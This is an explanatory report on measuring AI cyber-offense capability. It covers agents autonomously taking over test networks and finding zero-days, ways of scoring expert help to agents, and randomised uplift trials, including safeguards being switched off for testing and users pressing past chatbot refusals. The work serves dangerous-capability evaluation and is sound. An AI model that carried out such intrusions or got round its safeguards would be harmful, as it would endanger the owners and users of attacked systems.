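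AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from three completions of the range to six could be luck, for the reason given earlier, but together with the first successes on Cooling Tower it probably reflects a real improvement.

By August, a model that anyone can download could complete all 32 steps. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, reports that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, barely further than Opus 4.6 in April, but Opus 4.6 never finished. Measuring an agent's ability therefore requires both the average and the success rate.

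These results support only the claim that an agent can sometimes take over the whole of a small, weakly defended network without further help once somebody has given it a way in. The builders had put weaknesses in the network for the agent to find, nobody was defending the network, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could successfully attack a well-defended system.

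### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy partly to answer that question. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the range tests whether a model can find and exploit a route through a company network when nobody has planted one. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI spent five months building and hardening the range.

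GPT-6.2 Astra beat the range in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve wins in a row is strong evidence of reliability, though not of perfection, since an agent with a true success rate of 78% would do it about one time in twenty. The success rates can't separate the two Astra models, but time and cost can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. (News reports tended to quote 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, which was the fastest run.)

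Because every completed run succeeded, the expected cost per success is the average cost of a run. The median is only a rough substitute, because a few expensive runs would raise the average without changing the median. Neither figure includes the five months of human work on the range.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a careful account of the test's limits. The most awkward is that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but they started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI plans to split the next version into two tests, one starting outside the network and one starting inside.

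The mistake means the test can't show that the models would have got in from outside. The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence of that. But the mistake hardly weakens the evidence about planning, because even with the extra access the models had to find their own route through the network, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to find one. The internet was also off, so the Astra models could not look anything up. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had never seen models do in its ranges. Zero Energy is therefore much better evidence than The Last Ones that an agent can plan an attack without a human. It is also relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" risk threshold, one version of which requires a new attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal".

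Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models would have gone undetected on a live network or kept their access once somebody responded. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The range had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most company networks. Thesis9 notes that the small size gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

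GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, but AISI says that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The result comes from one set-up, so it doesn't show that Sol could never do the task.

### FrontierCyber

Evaluators built the Zero Energy network for a test, but Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark made of real products, such as phones, databases and hosted services, with the defences they have in practice. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and doesn't tell the model where to look. Every run of a challenge has the same starting configuration and objective.

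Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is 38% against 15%. (Irregular's earlier report gives Sol 19 of 197. The set of challenges was different, so that figure shouldn't go beside Astra's 86.)

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
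| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels look unreliable. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular predicts the difficulty before the runs, and it is probably hard to predict for an unknown flaw. The overall rise from 34 to 86 doesn't depend on the labels, so it deserves more weight than the change at any one difficulty level.

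GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. One affected a widely used database system, including its latest release at the time, and let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them. Nobody had told the model that either flaw existed.

FrontierCyber therefore gives good evidence that an agent can find a new way into a product by itself. It gives less evidence about whole attacks, because each challenge has one objective that Irregular chose, and breaking a database is only part of robbing a company. A flaw's usefulness also depends on the access an attacker starts with. The phone flaw, for example, helps only an attacker who already has an app on the phone with permission to read messages.

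Irregular says that successful runs were also much cheaper with GPT-6 Astra than with Sol, assuming the same price per token. This comparison leaves out failed runs, so it doesn't give an attacker's expected cost per success. Failed runs could make up a large part of that cost, because most Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved.

AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, and GPT-6 Astra beat it in every completed run. Irregular concludes that the same model's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", and the model solved no Elite challenge. Both findings can be true. A company network has many machines and settings, and an attacker needs only one chain of mistakes among them. A well-protected single product gives the attacker much less to exploit. "Hardened" is too vague a word for comparing the tests, so the comparison should rest on which defences were running in each.

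### What this mode does well, and what it leaves out

The main advantage of autonomous mode is that an evaluator can repeat the test. An expert can attempt The Last Ones properly only once, because on a second try they already know the solution. Ten human attempts would need ten experts and about 200 hours of work, and the experts would differ in skill, mood and familiarity with the tools. An agent starts fresh every time, and the evaluator can run many copies at once. The evaluator can also compare two models by swapping one for the other and keeping everything else the same. AISI could do this even with two versions of Mythos Preview.

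Testing an agent alone is also cheap to run, though not necessarily to set up. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, which would not pay for many days of a good security expert's time. Building the range was the expensive part, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Tests on real products can also be hard to repeat, because once a developer fixes a flaw that an agent has found, a later model can't face quite the same challenge unless the evaluator keeps the old version.

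Some of the gaps in these results come from the particular tests, not from testing an agent alone. An autonomous test could include defenders, and AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Defenders could change the results a lot. GPT-6 Astra is far better than Sol at breaking in, but on Irregular's short tasks about avoiding detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. *AgentCyberRange* also found in June that agents left warning signals when defences were active. Its broader finding, that agents were far from reliable at complete attacks, is already out of date for networks like Zero Energy.

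Testing an agent alone can't show what a person could do with the model, however good the range is. Irregular suggests that a model that can run a whole campaign could also guide an unskilled user through one. That is plausible, but explaining an attack to a beginner is a different task from carrying it out, and these tests don't require the model to explain anything. They also don't show whether an expert could have rescued a failed run, such as any of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on Zero Energy.

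## How to test an expert working with a model

Experts vary in skill, and an expert who joins a test may already know the answer or end up doing the hard part of the task. The evaluator has to decide what the expert is allowed to do, and that decision can change the score as much as switching to a different model would.

Researchers tried three arrangements in 2023 and 2024. In the first, a person acted as a relay, running the model's commands and sending back the output and errors. In the second, the evaluator split the task into fixed subtasks before the run. In the third, a person set each subtask during the run, after reading the agent's report on the previous one. The models in these studies, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are far weaker than today's, so the scores are poor evidence of what an expert adds now. The methods are still worth knowing, as are their mistakes, which would be just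 as easy to make with a newer model.

### Relaying commands and errors

The chatbots tested in *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) couldn't run commands, so certified penetration testers ran the commands for them. The testers had to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they saw an obvious mistake, and report the results without comment. GPT-4 broke into 5 of 13 practice machines this way and completed 95 of 182 steps. This is close to a score for the model alone, even though an expert did all the typing.

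The test included a little expert help, because the testers made two reasonable exceptions. When the model asked for a program with a graphical window, they used their own expertise to operate it and then described what they had done. They also corrected instructions that would have worked in an older version of a tool.

The PentestGPT software divides the work among three modules, which plan the attack, write the commands and condense the output. It raised the number of completed steps by 228.6% over plain GPT-3.5. A person ran the commands in both conditions, so the figure measures what the software added, not what the person added. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PentestGPT, nevertheless treat it as validating collaboration between humans and AI.

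PentestGPT also lets its user revise the plan, and some users did much more than relay information. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration video in which one of PentestGPT's developers worked out for himself that a firewall was blocking a tool, picked out the most useful part of some output for the model, and read an exploit and wrote a script to run it. *AutoPentest* (2025) likewise describes the user as suggesting steps and pointing out relevant results. Two evaluators could therefore both report a score "with PentestGPT" after testing very different things.

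Isozaki and colleagues tried to fix this with 25 written rules, including a limit of five tries on most steps. They tested GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 13 machines with 152 steps in total. GPT-4o completed 52 steps (34%) and Llama 65 (43%), but neither model took full control of any machine without failing a step. When a model failed a step, the tester gave it the right command and the result, and the test went on. This is a good way to find out which kinds of step are hard, but it would be misleading to call 34% GPT-4o's success rate at hacking, because it had this help after every failed step.

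The 25 rules don't fully prevent hints. One rule forbids them, but another lets the tester choose "one that will be successful" when the model lists many possible scouting commands. Only a tester who knows the solution can follow that second rule, and each such choice reveals part of the solution.

The human role may also have affected which model won. Llama tended to give general advice, so the testers had to ask it which command to run, and Isozaki and colleagues suspect this helped it. They also had to keep adding rules to make different testers behave alike.

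### Did feedback help in the NYU study?

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, tested models with and without a person on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from a competition at New York University. They concluded that human feedback can significantly reduce failures, but their counts don't clearly support this.

The person's role is unclear. In one description, the person acts as a relay, copying the challenge into a chat, running the code that comes back, returning any errors, and stopping after three wrong answers in a row. In another, the person is a CTF expert who steers the model by giving hints, asking leading questions and correcting mistakes.

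The labels on the results are confusing too. In one table, GPT-4 solved 11 of 21 challenges. The table is captioned as the fully automated workflow, but Shao and colleagues discuss it as part of their experiments with a person. In a later table, also labeled as the automated workflow, GPT-4 solved 12 of 26. If the first table describes the tests with a person, GPT-4 solved 52% of challenges with help and 46% without.

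Those percentages come from different sets of challenges. The set of 21, which both modes shared, leaves out four web challenges and an easy one called "r u alive". GPT-4 solved 12 challenges alone. At most five of those were among the extra challenges, so it solved at least 7 of the 21. It also solved at least one web challenge, since about 16% of its attempts at them succeeded, so it solved at most 11 of the 21. Having a person therefore helped solve between zero and four more challenges.

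The number of tries also differed. GPT-4 alone had ten runs at each challenge, while the person gave up after three wrong answers in a row. This difference favoured the automated mode and may have hidden some of the benefit of feedback.

Of the five models in the table of 21, only DeepSeek Coder corrected a wrong answer on its second or third try, so passing errors back to the models barely helped. A real hint could work, though. DeepSeek failed a puzzle about circles until someone typed "please generate an image with your python code". GPT-4 solved two of the four cryptography challenges in that table, but none in its automated runs. Expert advice may well have helped on a few challenges, but we can't tell how much from a study that mixes advice with relayed errors.

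Shao and colleagues also describe a contest in which eight student teams had to solve the 26 challenges through ChatGPT. One team told it, "I am simply a vessel to provide you information". The teams solved between 2 and 12 challenges, about six on average. The 1,176 teams in the ordinary competition also averaged about six, while GPT-4 alone solved 12. The comparison isn't fair enough to show that people made the model worse. The student teams and the ordinary teams were different people under different rules, GPT-4 had ten runs per challenge, and the students were not supposed to rely fully on their own knowledge.

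### Fixed subtasks

Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of 40 CTF tasks, has a mode that avoids the problem of inconsistent helpers by splitting tasks into subtasks in advance and giving them to the agent one at a time. In a hypothetical task, the agent might have to find the file that handles logins, then the mistake in it, and then the flag.

Every model gets the same subtasks as help, and the evaluator can repeat the test as often as the budget allows. Nobody intervenes during the run, so this is autonomous mode with very detailed instructions. Comparing it with a run without subtasks can show what stops an agent. If the agent succeeds only with the subtasks, it can probably carry out the steps but not plan them.

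A fixed list is a poor stand-in for an expert, though. Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) point out in *AUTOPENBENCH* that a person, unlike a list, can change the plan after reading what the agent has found. The list also comes from a known solution, so it steers the agent away from every dead end and can't be written for a target that nobody has broken into yet. For example, an evaluator could not have written one for Zero Energy before a model had beaten it.

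### AutoPenBench: subtasks from a live guide

Gioacchini and colleagues built a benchmark of 33 vulnerable systems, each with a hidden flag. They designed 22 to test basic skills, and the other 11 contain real flaws that were already public. They ran GPT-4o on all 33 in autonomous mode and again with a human guide. The guided version works as a loop:

1. The guide types a subtask, such as "Infiltrate the target machine as 'student' user".
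2. The agent works on it alone. At each step it summarises what it knows, decides what to do next and runs a command.
3. Before each new step, the model judges whether the subtask is finished.
4. When it is finished, or the agent reaches a limit, the agent writes a report. The harness then clears the agent's memory and leaves it only the report.
5. The guide reads the report and types the next subtask.

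| Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Basic skills (22) | 6 | 13 |
| Real flaws (11) | 1 | 8 |
| All (33) | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |

Steering helped the agent complete 14 more tasks, a gain of 42 percentage points. On the real flaws, it seems to have helped mostly before the attack. Alone, the agent located every target but identified the flaw in only about half of them. With a guide, it identified all 11 flaws and exploited nine, though it ran out of steps on one of those nine before finishing.

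*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, still cites this result as showing that human-machine collaboration makes agents more efficient. The experiment supports a narrower claim, for several reasons.

The guided agent had a human guide, and its harness also cleared its memory after every subtask, while the autonomous agent kept adding to one long history. Models in 2024 often lost track of long histories, and Gioacchini and colleagues attribute some of the guided agent's success to clearing the memory. To separate the two effects, they would have needed another arm, in which a second copy of the model wrote the subtasks and the harness cleared the memory in the same way. If the agent in that arm had also solved about 20 tasks, the human would have added almost nothing.

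The guide may also have passed on the solution. The benchmark includes a reference solution for every task, and Gioacchini and colleagues don't say who the guide was or whether that person had seen the solutions. In one sample subtask, the guide tells the agent to "keep exploring" for a weak configuration, which implies that the agent hasn't found the right one yet. In another, the guide tells the agent to correct a mistake it made in using a particular weakness, which confirms that the weakness is worth pursuing. A good expert might give the same advice without knowing the answer, but would sometimes send the agent down a dead end that a guide with the solution can avoid.

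There is some evidence that the guide held back. The guided agent still failed 12 tasks, and on one of them it kept trying the wrong type of attack to the end. A guide who was dictating answers would surely have stopped that. If the guide leaked answers at all, the leak was probably partial, but nobody can work out its size from the score.

The study also didn't test humans working alone, so it can't measure uplift. Someone qualified to guide the agent might have solved nearly all 33 tasks without it, because the reference solutions take only 3 to 19 commands and a popular hacking toolkit already contains exploits for all the real flaws. If such experts would have solved 90% alone, the uplift would be 64 − 90 = −26 points. They would have done better without the agent, even though their guidance raised its score by 42 points.

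Luck is a smaller worry, because a difference of 14 tasks out of 33 is too big to put down to chance. But the main comparison appears to use one run per task, and when Gioacchini and colleagues ran the autonomous agent ten times on one of the basic tasks, it exploited the flaw in only four runs. Luck could therefore explain smaller differences within a category, such as the rise from three to four of the six network tasks.

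### How a rule for the human can decide the score

In *PentestGPT*, the software with GPT-4 solved 6 of 7 easy machines and 2 of 4 medium ones. It did much worse in a 2026 comparison, where the person worked under tighter rules.

In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compared their autonomous system with PentestGPT, which a human operated, on seven vulnerable services of a practice machine. Both systems used GPT-4o and had ten runs per service. APT-Agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84%), and PentestGPT succeeded in 13 (19%).

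The operator could copy and paste, and could type simple prompts that followed from PentestGPT's own feedback, but could not add any expertise. Li and colleagues also counted a run as a failure if it needed more than three human interventions, but their main text doesn't define an intervention. If pasting in one command's output counts, PentestGPT had to finish the attack in about three commands. APT-Agent was allowed 30 rounds for each stage of the attack and needed an average of 4.6 to 17.3 rounds in total, depending on the service, with one command or set of commands per round. A cap of about three commands would therefore have made almost every PentestGPT run fail. If only corrections count, the cap was much milder. PentestGPT's 13 successes suggest that Li and colleagues didn't count every paste, but don't prove it.

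The different targets may explain some of PentestGPT's fall. Either way, the 84% and 19% can't show whether an expert helps an agent. The two systems had different harnesses, and the rules kept the operator's expertise out of the test. (APT-Agent had human help too, although it came before the run. Where an attack depended on guessing a password, Li and colleagues supplied a short list that contained the right one.)

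A cap on interventions can change the score a lot. Suppose an expert and an agent work on 20 tasks. They solve 2 with no interventions, 4 more with one to three, and 8 more with four to ten, and they never solve the other 6. The same runs would score 10% with a cap of zero, 30% with a cap of three, and 70% with a cap of ten. Evaluators should therefore let runs continue past the lower caps and publish the success rate at every cap, so that readers can choose the one that fits the attacker they have in mind.

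The choice of person also matters. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also compared an autonomous system with PentestGPT. An undergraduate with limited experience ran PentestGPT on ten targets, and a PhD student with more experience ran it on eleven different ones. If PentestGPT did better on one set, nobody could tell whether the student or the targets made the difference. Giving each student half of each set would have avoided this without extra work.

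### Three ways to measure the help

Counting interventions is the simplest measure, but it requires a strict definition of an intervention and ignores how much each one helped. Gioacchini and colleagues published logs of the simplest AutoPenBench task, which the agent solved both alone and with a human guide. The agent needed 17 actions alone and 10 with the guide, who gave it five subtasks. But the guided agent also guessed the password early, so the guide's help doesn't explain the whole difference.

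The evaluator should record the expert's working time separately from elapsed time, because working time measures how much of an expert's time an attacker would need. Shen and colleagues report that gathering information took an average of 1,199 seconds with PentestGPT and 220 seconds with their autonomous system. The 1,199 seconds include the student's reading and typing, but also any time spent waiting for tools to finish, which an attacker's expert could use to run other attacks.

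*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) measured expert help in bits of information. The agent proposes several possible next actions, and the expert picks the best. Choosing one of N options supplies log₂(N) bits, so a choice between two supplies 1 bit and a choice among eight supplies 3. The bits from separate choices add up.

In this invented run, an agent gets help three times and then succeeds:

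| What the expert did | Interventions | Expert minutes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked one of 8 next steps the agent proposed | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Typed "continue" when the agent paused | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Read the target's code, then chose between 2 routes | 1 | 45 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 58 | 4 |

An agent choosing at random among its own proposals would make the same two choices with probability 1/2⁴, or 1 in 16. If the rest of the attack is reliable, an attacker without an expert would need about 16 runs on average to succeed. At $10 a run, $160 would replace 58 minutes of expert work. If the expert had supplied 10 bits instead of 4, the attacker would need about 1,000 runs and $10,000, and the expert would look like much better value.

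The estimate of 16 runs is probably too high, because some of the options the expert rejected might have worked too. But it assumes that the target doesn't change, as does the cost formula for autonomous runs, and the attacker must also be able to recognise a success.

An expert's contribution can look very different in bits than in minutes. The expert in the table spent most of the hour on a choice worth a single bit. Bits are the better measure for an evaluator who wants to know how close a model is to working alone, and minutes are better for one worried about a group with too few skilled staff.

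Bits measure the expert's help well only when the expert chooses among the agent's own ideas. In the Caesar puzzle, the expert typed "read line 13 backwards". If the agent would have proposed this once in 1,000 tries, the four-word hint was worth about 10 bits. If the agent would never have proposed it, no number of retries could replace the hint, and the evaluator should record it as the expert's own contribution. An expert who could have objected but stayed silent has also told the agent something, so the evaluator should decide before the run when the expert gets a choice.

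### A protocol

The experts should resemble the attacker's staff. To represent a state team, they should be people who break into hardened systems for a living. A university's best student may be a fair match for a smaller criminal group. The test needs several experts, because a result from one might apply only to that person, and each should work on a random mix of targets. They should also practise with the agent beforehand, or the test will partly measure how fast they learn to use it.

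The expert must not have seen the target, its solution or another team's attempt. Someone else who knows the solution can fix broken servers, but shouldn't talk to the expert about anything else. If the challenge is public, somebody has probably posted the answer online, so the evaluator should block or record the expert's web searches. Afterwards, the evaluator should ask the expert whether they recognised the challenge.

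These precautions make the test expensive because each expert can attempt a target only once. To get three attempts at each of 20 targets, an evaluator needs 60 different expert-target pairings, such as six experts attempting ten targets each.

The evaluator should then decide how much help to allow. The following scale runs from least to most:

| Level of help | Example | Who gets credit for the step |
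|---|---|---|
| None | Software restarts a crashed server | The model |
| Choice | "Take your second option" | The model for the idea, the expert for choosing it |
| Direction | "Go back to the web server" | The expert for the plan, the model for carrying it out |
| Specific knowledge | "This version stores passwords differently" | The expert for the insight, the model for using it |
| Work | The expert writes the exploit | The expert |

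Each run should have a maximum level of help, and the expert shouldn't go above it even to rescue a run that is about to fail. Relaying a command exactly as the model wrote it counts as no help, but correcting a typo in it counts as a very small amount of specific knowledge. If the expert supplies a missing file or operates a graphical program, the log should record that separately from advice.

The log should contain every human input and everything the agent proposed, including what the expert rejected. It should also record how many minutes the expert worked and any research they did or code they wrote outside the chat. The evaluator should save a copy of the agent's memory and the target's state just before each intervention.

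Those copies let evaluators divide the credit fairly between the expert and the agent. They can restore a copy and have the agent continue without the help, perhaps ten times. If the agent succeeds in eight of the ten runs, the expert mostly saved time, but if it never succeeds, the help was probably essential. Suppose an expert and an agent solve 14 of 20 tasks together, and in five of those 14 the agent usually succeeds from the restored copy without help. The expert's help was then important in about nine tasks, not all 14.

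A percentage such as "the model did 80% of the work" is much less useful. It could refer to commands, minutes or ideas, and one essential hint might make up only 1% of the run by any of these measures.

The evaluator also needs an arm in which the model works alone with the same harness, tools and budget. If the harness clears the agent's memory after each subtask in one arm, it should do so in the other. The evaluator should also send the solo agent a standard message at the points where an expert might have spoken. Shao and colleagues' automated system did something similar when the model needed input, sending "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgment". Software sends the message and it contains no advice, so the agent is still working alone. If it does nearly as well as the agent working with an expert, the pauses were helping more than the expertise.

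To report uplift as well as the gain from steering, the evaluator also needs comparable experts to attack the same targets without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

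## How to measure what people gain from a model

The hard part of measuring uplift (HA − H) is making the people with the model comparable to those without it. If people choose whether to use the model, those who use it may be keener or more skilled than the rest, which could explain any difference in results. In a randomised trial, people are given the model at random, so the two groups should differ only by luck and by whether they have the model.

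### How a trial works

The researchers recruit people at the skill levels they want to study and sort them into tiers, such as novices and system administrators. Within each tier, they give the model to a random half, so that most of the skilled people can't end up in one group by accident. Both groups then attack the same targets with the same tools, time limit and pay.

Pay matters because incentives may have a dramatic effect on how participants perform, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. Results from a volunteer who loses interest after an hour are a poor guide to what a criminal who expects to make money could do.

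The control group, which works without the model, should normally have a search engine, since an attacker without AI would have one. But search engines now show AI-written answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Both kinds of AI access make uplift look smaller. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as everyone else, a true uplift of 18 points would be measured as about 14.

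Some people given access to the model will ignore it. The researchers should still count them in that group, because they may be the most skilled, and removing them would then leave the two groups unequal in skill. The trial therefore measures the effect of having access to the model, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well.

The model also has to stay the same throughout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed, because an update partway through would give early and late participants different help. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, in cybersecurity and other fields. Recurring problems included fast-changing models and participants' growing familiarity with AI.

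At the end, the researchers compare how many people in each group finished, how far the others got, and how long the work took. How far people got is the most useful measure when hardly anyone finishes. If people reach stage two of a ten-stage attack without the model and stage eight with it, the completion rate is still zero in both groups.

### Why average times can mislead

It seems natural to average the time of everyone who finished, but the model can change who finishes. Here is an invented trial with ten people in each group and a limit of eight hours:

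| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Four strong participants | Finish in 2, 2, 3 and 3 hours | Finish in 1, 1, 2 and 2 hours |
| Four average participants | Don't finish | Finish in 6, 6, 7 and 7 hours |
| Two weak participants | Don't finish | Don't finish |
| Average time of finishers | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |

The model saved every strong participant an hour and helped four more people finish. Yet the average finisher took 60% longer with it, because the average now includes slower people who would otherwise have failed. A model can also appear to save time if it confuses weaker participants until they give up, since only fast people are left in the average.

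The researchers can avoid this by counting everyone. They could report the share of each group that had finished after each hour. In the invented trial, 20% of the group without the model and 40% of the group with it had finished after two hours. After eight hours, the shares were 40% and 80%. They could also report the median time, treating non-finishers as slower than the limit, which gives six hours with the model and more than eight without it.

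### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial of this kind with people less skilled than expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). RAND divided them into novices and technical participants, and gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours, and those with access used the models as chatbots (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

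The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each a series of steps that participants had to complete from start to finish.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed of finishers with AI, compared with finishers without it | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

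The uplift estimates for completing the chains were generally not statistically significant, so differences of that size could plausibly have come from chance in how people were assigned to groups. The speed figures weren't significant either, and they have the problem described above because they cover only people who finished. The true speedup for any given novice could be larger than 2.2 times if AI helped some slow novices finish, or smaller if it discouraged others from finishing.

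Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates can't show whether AI helped with them. A model that did half the work could still leave the completion rate near zero, just as a useless model would.

The results by stage are more informative, and show that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think that AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every step. That explanation fits the kind of help a chatbot gives. It can explain what a tool is for and which command to type first, but the novice still has to run everything and notice when something has gone wrong.

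Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A real novice would face such refusals too, so an estimate of how much the public product helps should include them. But they make the trial a poor measure of how much the same models could help someone who had got around the safeguards. The AI Security Institute switched safeguards off when it tested agents on Zero Energy, so its results differ from RAND's partly because of the safeguards.

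The larger gain for novices may reflect skill-levelling, in which AI helps less skilled people more, as researchers have found in other kinds of work. Technical participants may also have had little room to improve, if most of them could already complete the easiest chain without help. A group that succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, however good the model is.

### How many people a trial needs

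The 18-point estimate would be a serious finding if it were reliable. A trial's statistical power is the chance that it gives a significant result when a gain of that size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, at which a useless model would produce a significant result one time in twenty.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

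p₁ is the success rate without the model, p₂ is the rate with it, and p̄ is the average of the two. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 30% of novices succeed alone and 48% succeed with the model, the part in brackets is about 1.92. Its square is 3.69, and dividing by 0.18² gives 114 people per group, or 228 in total.

The difference is squared at the bottom of the formula, so small gains are very expensive to detect:

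| Success without the model | Success with it | Uplift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 30 points | 42 |
| 30% | 48% | 18 points | 114 |
| 30% | 40% | 10 points | 356 |
| 30% | 35% | 5 points | 1,377 |

RAND's trial had 157 participants in two skill tiers. Its published summary doesn't include the number of novices, but if half were novices, there were about 39 in each group. With groups that size and the same 30% starting rate, a true gain of 18 points would produce a statistically significant result only about 37% of the time. The trial had even less chance of confirming a 5-point gain for technical participants.

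Small trials also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 39 people per group, only a difference of about 22 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true gain is 18 points, every trial of that size that finds a significant gain will overstate it.

Showing that novices gain more than technical people is even harder, because the researchers have to compare two uplifts, each with its own error. To detect the 13-point gap between RAND's two estimates with 80% power, they would need over 400 people in each of the four groups, or more than 1,600 altogether. It is plausible that AI helps novices more, but RAND's trial is only weak evidence for it.

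*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. At that threshold, the 18-point example needs about 194 people per group instead of 114. The stricter threshold makes sense for a company advertising a product, but it seems less suitable for a safety test, where missing a real gain may do more harm than a false alarm. The paper also recommends reporting the size of the effect and its margin of error, which is more useful to a safety team than either threshold.

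Some researchers don't think statistical power should dominate the design. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats such a study as mainly descriptive, with researchers directly watching how people and AI work together, and considers the usual rules about sample size less binding. This is a reasonable way to find out why people get stuck. RAND's onboarding result is a finding of this kind, and it may be more useful than the completion rate to someone deciding which step of an attack to defend. But observing 20 people can't establish whether a model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points or 25, and the paper accepts that larger studies are better, other things being equal.

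### No detected effect is not the same as no effect

A non-significant result means only that the trial couldn't rule out zero gain. The trial may not have ruled out a large gain either. The confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, shows whether a large gain is still plausible.

RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but assuming, as above, 39 novices per group and success rates of 30% and 48%, a rough interval runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 39. The data are therefore consistent both with the chatbot not helping novices at all and with it more than doubling their success rate. It would be accurate to write "we found no significant uplift" but not "the model provides no uplift."

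To support a claim of no important uplift, researchers have to decide before the study how large a gain would matter, then show that the true gain is probably smaller. If they choose 10 percentage points and the model actually adds nothing to a 30% success rate, they would need about 260 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain that large.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a standard sentence for reporting results, which names the population, the AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. For RAND's best-known number, it might read: "Among novices attempting the easiest of three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026, access to 2025 chatbots raised completion by an estimated 18 points compared with no AI access." This sentence is clumsy, but it would prevent most of the misreadings.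 The margin of error should follow, along with a warning against applying the result to other models or people.

The warning about other models matters most now. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to a newer agent in 2026, it solved them all with little guidance. Something similar happened in biology, where a 2025 trial had found no gain for novices attempting laboratory work. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reanalysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models did better. So the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that had held them back. When a trial finds no uplift, the weakness of that year's models may be a bigger reason than the limits of novices.

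### Meta's study mixed practice with assistance

The value of random assignment is easier to see in a study that didn't use it. One example is Meta's 2024 test of whether its Llama 3 405B model helped people to hack, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 62 Meta employees, of whom 31 were experts in offensive security and 31 had technical backgrounds but weren't security experts. Wan and colleagues call the second group novices, though many of them would probably have counted as technical participants in RAND's trial.

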